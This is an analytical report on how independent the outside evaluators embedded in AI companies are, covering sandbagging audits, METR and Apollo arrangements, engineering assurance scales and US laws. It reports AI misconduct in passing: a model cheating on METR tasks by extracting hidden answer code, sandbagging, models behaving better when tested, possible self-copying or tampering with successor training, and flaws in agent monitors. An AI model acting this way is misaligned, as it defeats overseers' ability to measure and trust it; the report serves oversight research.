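Anthropic checked random samples of 500 transcripts from biological and chemical evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This puts upper bounds of 0.6 and 1 percent on the share of transcripts with sandbagging, but only for sandbagging that the grader model could recognise.

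The choice of regrader can matter more than the size of the sample. After the training in Zhou's experiment, Llama rejected 43 percent of the model's wrong answers and Gemma only 8 percent. If they caught inflated grades at those rates and found none in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the share of inflated grades would be 2.3 percent with Llama and about 12 percent with Gemma.

A sample from the whole run can also miss a problem that appears late. If 5 percent of grades are inflated in the last tenth of training and none before, the overall rate is 0.5 percent, and a random sample of 300 grades has a 22 percent chance of including no inflated ones. A sample of 300 from the last tenth would almost certainly include some. Self-graded training can go well for a long time before it collapses, so an auditor should sample each stage separately.

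If an expert needs 20 minutes per case, regrading 300 cases takes 100 hours. To rule out a fault rate above 0.01 percent, the expert would have to check 30,000 cases, which would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. For faults that rare, auditors will have to rely on programs or judge models for most of the checking, and judge models may make the same errors they are meant to detect.

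## How independent the outside evaluators inside AI labs are

An auditor can regrade old training episodes or rerun a saved checkpoint only if the developer provides them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see much more of this material. The evaluators bring their own staff and methods, which gives most of them reasonable technical independence. But the companies still control much of what the evaluators can examine and some of what they can publish.

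### The promises of September 2026

AI companies promised this access after autonomous systems run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also pledged, more loosely, to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

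On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for such arrangements. Besides the limits on payment and other business, the five conditions require that:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and AI companies do not own or govern them.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time, to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
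4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, and their organisations would gain from the access they demanded. Even so, most of the letter's conditions match what the National Research Council wanted for the Space Shuttle's evaluators in 1993. The main omission is that no condition clearly lets evaluators choose what to examine. Intermetrics lacked that power when the Shuttle program cut its search short.

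### Why evaluators want to see the training

Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with its successor's training, long before any outsider tests it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

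METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol demonstrates how little a late test can settle. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

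| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It did find the cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports open misbehaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. But if the next model misbehaves less, training may have either removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it, and a test of the finished model could look the same either way. METR concluded that outsiders can't tell which has happened without deep access to internal systems.

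METR and Apollo Research both want this access for their own work, but their argument is sound. Evaluators could use training records to tell the two explanations apart, which they can't do from the finished model. For example, they might find that misbehaviour disappeared only from the episodes that a monitor could see.

### What each agreement allows

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish. 春夏冬 (2026) adds in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early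 discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal between the two companies and among the evaluators.

| Arrangement | Access | Choice of questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | METR's own risk assessments, and reviews of Anthropic's reports | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto, but has redacted non-public evidence |
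| Accenture at Anthropic | Planned to be comparable to an employee's | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | No industry standard for reporting yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
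| METR at OpenAI | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI's general principles allow time for fixes and redaction requests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and past transcripts | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Transluce has editorial control, with redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
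| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like independent evaluation. Its researchers analyse what happens inside a model during training, and OpenAI's staff use the results to make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but the public has little reason to treat it as an outside check.

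The others have more technical independence. METR designs its own searches and experiments, and Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models available to it. Their main weakness is that they work from material the company has selected, so even an expert analysis can miss a problem that appears only in transcripts they never received.

### Control over what evaluators see

Within a month of the agreements, Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing publicly about the scope of Apollo's assessment. In November, Apollo said it would cover training, evaluations and internal use. In December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety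 group, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

Part of the disagreement could be about timing, since OpenAI had described a two-stage assessment and might have meant to start narrowly and provide the rest later. But Meinke's complaint was about the full scope. Apollo needs evidence from training, safety tests and internal use to assess its four claims, and it can't tell from good access to one part of one run whether models attempted subversion elsewhere. The dispute also resembles what happened to Intermetrics, because the organisation under review is again interpreting the limits of the review, although Apollo was at least free to complain in public.

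Transluce reports a similar limit in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, though a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

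The rules on talking to employees may matter more than the rules on data. OpenAI has approved a list of staff for Apollo to talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence without someone breaking the rules. This restriction could discourage staff from reporting problems, as fear of retaliation did for some staff at Boeing.

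Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging tool where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

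On the available evidence, OpenAI has not kept Altman's September promise. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the program and accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both companies announced, at least in the access it gives METR.

### Control over what evaluators publish

OpenAI set out its general position on publication in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, companies would get time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, and could request redactions. A delay can be justified when a finding would help someone attack a system, but it also means a company may learn of a fault well before the public does and can describe it first.

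According to the evaluators' own announcements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. These terms therefore don't give OpenAI a right to suppress bad results, but it can leave a bad result without its supporting evidence.

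Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This keeps casual or mistaken remarks out of its reports, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence from its own staff. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The other restriction is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The main reason to put evaluators inside companies is the danger from these models. Under these terms, the public wouldn't learn about that danger until OpenAI released the model, which it might never do.

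OpenAI has agreed that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Transluce can take disputes to the company's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This resembles the arrangement the Council advises, in which evaluators can report to a group outside the program they are checking. The committee is separate from the teams that train the models, though it is still part of OpenAI's governing structure.

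### Money and the next invitation

Payment is a smaller problem than it was for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR announced in its August *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. It does accept free access to models from the companies it evaluates, and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so its staff would lose a useful tool if a company withdrew that access.

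Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because Anthropic is paying it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, several times what one company would contribute to the voluntary fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work and may depend on the contract much more.

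An evaluator that takes no payment can still want further access from the company. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce hopes to follow it in early 2027 with a broader assessment and deeper access. OpenAI has agreed to this in principle, but the two sides have not settled the details. Apollo's pilot lasts four months. With terms this short, OpenAI could drop an evaluator it found too critical by letting the agreement lapse, which would attract less attention than dismissing it.

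The inequality for auditors who depend on a client also applies to outside evaluators inside AI labs, with V as the value of future access instead of future profit. A fixed term of several years, with a named third party to settle disputes, would protect them better than a pooled fund alone would.

### What METR's reviews have found

Of these evaluators, METR has the longest published record, so its reports are the best evidence of how the arrangements work in practice. It has also disclosed what each company was allowed to remove and how the company used that power.

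| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | No change to METR's conclusions |
| October 20 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | No redactions, and minor edits after Anthropic's comments |
| November 5 assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

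Anthropic used its power heavily in the third case, although the companies had more power in the first two and hardly used it. The most likely reason is that METR had seen much more confidential material by the third case. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive other data. As evaluators gain access, more of the evidence that persuades them is likely to be secret, so the rules on redaction become more important.

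**The October review.** Anthropic had reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They did not think the company's safeguards or training justified the same confidence. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would detect a higher risk.

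METR also wrote in its review that Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and that these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it allowed METR to include this. That counts in the company's favour, although nobody can rely on a company to do the same when the finding is worse.

**The November assessment.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

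*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review by METR, covers what Anthropic said on the subject in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for R&D acceleration.

Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about how to describe a number close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a substantial speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration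 of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out. This is the clearest example in METR's published work of an evaluator using inside access to correct what the public knew.

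But readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's own estimate. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Redaction is a more serious problem when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have read it differently.

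Ajeya Cotra had raised the general problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Evaluators therefore have to use a lot of judgement, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop proper standards if the evidence behind those judgements stays hidden.

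Anthropic answers that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and share reasoned conclusions. Both positions have merit, and a compromise would be to show the evidence that was redacted to a second evaluator, who could report whether it reached the same conclusion. The public would still depend on experts, but on more than one group of them.

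**Did the reviews change anything?** On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not yet observed such an acceleration from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed, but Anthropic gave different grounds from METR's and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

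Earlier criticism had less visible results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same subject in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR again thought that it understated the acceleration. Anthropic decided each time how to respond to METR's criticism.

The most concrete findings came from attacks on the companies' own monitoring. In March a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises needed only one or two people, and they revealed faults that engineers could fix without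 first agreeing on how dangerous the models were.

### Too close, too small and without authority

METR uses the models of the companies it evaluates, works in their offices and needs their permission to return, so critics can fairly object that it is too close to them. If METR relies on a company's model to analyse that company's records, METR and the company may also share errors, as related judge models do. METR's conduct so far gives the objection less support, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call a host's risk report inadequate in May, October and November of the same year. However, readers see only the published work.

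METR's size is a more serious limitation. Three people wrote the October review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", and six are working inside Anthropic. METR also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and made a preliminary agreement to test its monitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a spring pilot that also included Google and Meta. One organisation therefore supplies much of the outside scrutiny of several competing companies. If its methods have a blind spot, the same fault could go unnoticed at all of them.

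The extra money should let METR grow, but $71 million can't quickly produce experienced evaluators. The Forum's second condition, that companies embed several organisations, would reduce dependence on one group's judgement. OpenAI has nominally met this condition by choosing four organisations, but it gave each a different task, so they can't easily check one another's conclusions.

METR also has no formal authority to compel a company to provide records, stop a training run or delay a release. In June it warned readers that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on, but it defended the informal arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should operate before adding the friction of a formal relationship.

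That was a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it becomes less persuasive as companies cite outside evaluators to support decisions about much more capable models. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators only make its accountability easier to verify. On that view, METR needs good access and the freedom to publish, and someone else must have the power to act. The Shuttle's evaluators were in a similar position, since they could report a severe error but the program office could waive it.

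### Company teams and government institutes

Embedded evaluators are one of several groups that check AI companies. The next table compares them on the three kinds of independence.

| Evaluator | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own risk team | Knows the systems best, but shares the developers' tools and assumptions | Low, because the company sets its work and controls publication | None |
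| Embedded nonprofits, such as METR and Transluce | Own staff and methods, with the company's data | Partial, and higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI | Fairly high, apart from free access and the wish to return |
| Accenture | Own staff and methods | Not yet tested by a published dispute | Low, because Anthropic pays |
| UK AI Security Institute | High, with its own experts | Sets its own agenda, but depends on companies for access and time | High, because the government pays |

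A company's own team corresponds to the Council's internal or embedded form and has the same advantages of speed and familiarity. METR's tests of the monitoring systems suggest that such teams are not enough on their own. In three weeks, one or two outsiders found weaknesses that the people who ran those systems had missed.

Government institutes come closest to full independence on paper, because taxpayers fund them and they do not have to please a company to stay in business. But they can lack the access to finish a check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was unable to properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI fixed a problem, although the institute had the expertise and money to do so. The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that its own tests had confirmed the safeguards.

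## How much independence is worth its cost

Nobody could give every AI model the scrutiny that METR gives Anthropic's, because it would cost too much and there are too few evaluators. Engineers in other fields have faced the same shortage, and they mostly make the evaluator more independent when a failure could cause more harm.

### Scales that tie independence to harm

IEEE sorts software into four integrity levels in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. At level 4, a malfunction could kill someone or destroy the system, and nothing could reduce the damage. At level 3, the damage is serious, such as a permanent injury, but at least partly avoidable. The consequences are minor at level 2 and negligible at level 1. According to IEEE, regulators and other standards generally require level 4 software to undergo classical independent verification, which is done by a separate organisation with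 its own authority and budget. The modified form, in which the evaluators answer to the company managing the development, is appropriate for level 3. IEEE assigns no form of independence to the two lower levels.

An alternative version of the scale also considers how often the system will be in conditions that contribute to the error. If the error would be catastrophic, the software never drops below level 3, however rare those conditions are. If the error would cause only a "marginal" loss, which can include a severe injury, the software is at level 1 when those conditions are rare.

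NASA uses a project's cost as one of its main measures of what is at stake. It requires independent verification for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for those carrying significant radioactive material. Projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion need it only if their payload is in one of the two classes where NASA tolerates the least risk. The same applies to cheaper projects that NASA considers a high priority. If the agency can't afford to verify a qualifying project, the project must pay for the verification or obtain a waiver.

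The head of a NASA mission directorate can add other projects to the list, a power that earlier versions of the rule gave to the agency's chief of safety. The directorate head is also responsible for getting missions finished, so the change weakens managerial independence in deciding whether a project is checked at all.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) standard 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. A draft by IEC (1997) sets out who should assess such a system, depending on the harm it could cause.

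| Typical harm | Least independent assessor allowed | Assessor for new or complex designs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | The same |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | The same |

The stricter choice is more appropriate when the developers have little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is new, complex or not standardised. All of these apply to the most advanced AI models. Yokogawa, which sells functional safety assessments, says on its page *Functional Safety Assessments* that the 2010 edition kept the same steps.

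The IEC draft allows an "independent organisation" to be part of the developer's own company, as long as it has separate managers and resources. NASA's rule is stricter and excludes any company associated with the developer. The two bodies agree that greater potential harm calls for more separation from the developer, but they disagree on how much separation counts as full independence.

On some scales, assessments also become more frequent as the potential harm increases. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the IEC scale for the US government's mine safety researchers. They recommend no regular follow-up for equipment that could cause only minor injuries, but strongly recommend a third-party assessment every six months for equipment whose failure could threaten lives.

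Aviation applies independence to individual tasks. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists objectives that developers must meet, and some of them require people who did not develop an item to verify it. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts them as follows.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
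|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

In aviation, level A, which covers the most dangerous software, has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. Moving from level B to level A therefore changes who does the checking much more than what they check. Even at level A, more than half of the objectives don't need a separate person. The required independence is also fairly weak, because a colleague in the same company can provide it.

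### Experience rather than measurement

None of these scales appears to be based on measurements of how much harm each extra degree of independence prevents. IEEE's standards record a consensus among volunteers, and the organisation states that it does not test the information in them. NASA justifies its rule by argument and example. It blames the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 largely on software problems and a lack of thorough independent validation. That may be right, but one failure can't show how often independent validation would succeed.

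Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards as collections of expertise and of lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. Such standards are useful evidence about what goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about whether a separate department would have caught a fault that an independent colleague missed.

DO-178C does not state why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018, *Explicate ’78*) reconstructed the argument from what the standard contains or implies. They had difficulty identifying the reasons that connect its evidence to its conclusions, and observed that the standard relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. Independent checks of the code would therefore do little about a wrong requirement, such as the one behind the Lambert routine's failure in 1992.

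Flight records could hardly settle whether 33 independent objectives work better than 21 for level A. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion flight hours.

The similarity between the scales is not strong evidence either, because they are partly based on one another. The mining scale, for example, was adapted from the IEC one.

The basic idea is still sound, because the same improvement in detection is worth more when a failure would do more harm, but the exact steps of the scale are much harder to defend. A scale also helps only when someone has classified the software correctly, and nobody had classified the Lambert routine as safety-critical.

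### Four levels of assurance for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

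At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues thought the developers of the most advanced models should aim to reach this level soon. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

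By this description, METR's access at Anthropic partly meets AAL-2. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1 if, as Apollo complained, it covers only part of one model's training.

The AAL scale measures how much auditors must take on trust, whereas the IEC scale sets who should do the assessing based on the possible harm. The AAL scale doesn't measure financial independence, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a separate requirement, so an auditor that depends on a single client for its income could reach AAL-2 if the client gave it enough access.

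A more serious difficulty is that no one yet knows how to carry out an AAL-4 audit, the most demanding kind. By the logic of the engineering scales, a model that could cause very many deaths would need one. A developer can't solve this by spending more on evaluation today, but it can accept weaker assurance, limit what it builds and uses, or wait for better auditing methods.

### What the law requires

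American lawmakers have started to require or encourage independent evaluation of AI. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed their measures in November 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | The state designates qualified verifiers, but developers need not use them |
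| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot program can select up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against state standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A state commission can study whether such verifiers would be feasible and useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Verifiers could apply for a voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Large frontier developers would undergo an assessment every six months by federally licensed verifiers |
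| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal centre for AI standards would license most verifiers of catastrophic risk |

Of the state measures passed so far, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 are there because the companies agreed to it.

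California's law regulates the supply of verifiers but creates no demand for them. Organisations that want to act as verifiers under the program must obtain the state's designation by 2028, and a companion measure requires AI auditors to register by 2029. These rules could still matter if insurers or large customers start requiring a designated verifier. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result can decline the evaluation.

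A yearly audit may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. The FRONTIER AI Act's six-month interval matches the one Sammarco and Fries recommend for life-threatening mining equipment, but a mining machine usually changes much less in six months than an AI company's models do.

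Illinois and the FRONTIER AI Act base audit requirements mainly on the kind and size of the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would look at how people use the system. The same model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but only internal testing when it drafts emails. They would have lawmakers consider, for example, how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, and whether an existing regulator can already assess it.

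This works well for ordinary products, but a rule that applies only once a model has customers would not cover the internal use that worries METR and Apollo Research most.

### A rule for deciding

When a developer or regulator can put rough numbers on a risk, extra independence is worth buying if:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, and d is how much the extra check raises the chance of catching it in time. L is the loss avoided by catching the fault, and C is the full cost of the check, including any delay.

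In an invented example, a company wants to start using a new model internally. An outside evaluation would cost $8 million in fees and staff time and delay the model by four weeks, at $3 million a week, so C is $20 million. The company estimates a 2 percent chance of a serious fault and a $10 billion loss if one goes uncaught, so the expected loss is $200 million if nobody catches the fault. The evaluation is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of catching the fault by at least 10 percentage points.

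An evaluator that catches 80 percent of faults might seem certain to pass this test, but many of those faults would have come to light anyway. Suppose that the company's own team misses a share m of serious faults, that the outside evaluator misses the same share, and that their misses have a correlation of r. Suppose also that when only the outsider catches a fault, the company acts in time with probability a. Then, by the formula for shared errors:

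d = m(1 − m)(1 − r)a

The table assumes that each misses 20 percent of faults and that the company always acts on what the outsider finds.

| Correlation of misses (r) | Added chance of catching the fault (d) | Expected loss avoided | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | $32 million | Yes |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | $25.6 million | Yes |
| 0.4 | 9.6% | $19.2 million | No |
| 0.56 | 7.0% | $14.1 million | No |
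| 0.8 | 3.2% | $6.4 million | No |

The evaluation stops paying for itself once the correlation passes 0.375. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between frontier judge models, so an outside organisation that relied mainly on such a judge might not be worth $20 million here. Running a second judge model directly could still be worth the money. If it cost $100,000, it would be a bargain even at a correlation of 0.8.

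The three kinds of independence affect different parts of this formula. Technical independence lowers r. Managerial independence mostly raises a, because the evaluator can report to someone with the power and the motive to act. If the correlation is 0.2 but the company acts in time on only 70 percent of the outsider's findings, the benefit falls from $25.6 million to $17.9 million, which is less than the evaluation costs. Financial independence helps ensure that the evaluator reports what it finds.

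An outside evaluation is also less valuable when the internal team is very good. If the internal team and the outsider each missed only 5 percent of faults, the outsider could add at most 4.75 percentage points to the share of faults caught, worth $9.5 million in this example. A company might use this argument to refuse outside evaluators, but the argument relies on the company's own estimate of what its team misses, which an outsider would need to test.

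### Where the rule breaks down

The main problem is that nobody knows p, the probability that a frontier model has a dangerous fault. In the example, if d is 10 percent, the evaluation is worth $1 million when p is 0.1 percent and $100 million when p is 10 percent, and informed people could disagree about p by that much. The rule still gives a break-even point, here 2 percent, and a company that refuses the evaluation should be able to explain why it thinks the risk is lower than that.

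The engineering scales mostly avoid this problem by ignoring p. The IEC draft ranks systems by how many people a failure could hurt, and DO-178C ranks them by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Even IEEE's version with likelihoods uses how often the contributing conditions will occur, not how likely the software is to contain the error. Ignoring p is sensible when it is unknown, though it can lead to expensive checks of systems that were already safe. An early outside evaluation also helps people estimate p for later models, a benefit the rule leaves out.

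The rule also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. This makes sense for an insurer with many similar policies, but less sense for a loss from which nobody can recover, because no later successes can make up for it. It is therefore reasonable to spend more on independence against irreversible harm than the rule calls for. But with a large enough L, the rule would justify almost any check, however expensive, so evaluators still have to show that their work would catch something.

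A company and the public may also put different values on L. The company might bear only $500 million of the $10 billion loss. With d at 10 percent, a $20 million evaluation that just breaks even for society would then be worth only $1 million to the company, so it would sensibly refuse to pay. This difference is the best economic argument for a legal duty like the one in Illinois.

Finally, people may behave differently when they know that someone will check their work. In the example, an outside evaluator with a correlation of 0.4 reduces the expected loss from $40 million with only the internal team to $20.8 million, a saving of $19.2 million, which is slightly less than the cost. If developers also became more careful and p fell to 1.5 percent, the saving would rise to $24.4 million. If they became less careful because someone else was looking for faults, and p rose to 2.5 percent, the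 saving would fall to $14 million. The Air Force's experience and the Gujarat trial both suggest that people would take more care, but nobody has measured the effect in AI companies.

### Cheap inside checks with random outside ones

Developers can use both an internal team and outside evaluators. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), by the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, analyses a company that can use two kinds of auditor. The external auditor is honest, but the internal one is cheaper and might collude with the manager under review. The owners can use the external auditor partly to keep the internal one honest.

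A simplified calculation, which is not their full model, shows how this works. Suppose that an internal team gains b by letting a bad case pass and loses F if someone exposes it. An outsider rechecks a random share s of cases and recognises a bad one with probability q. The team does better by reporting honestly when:

s > b/(qF)

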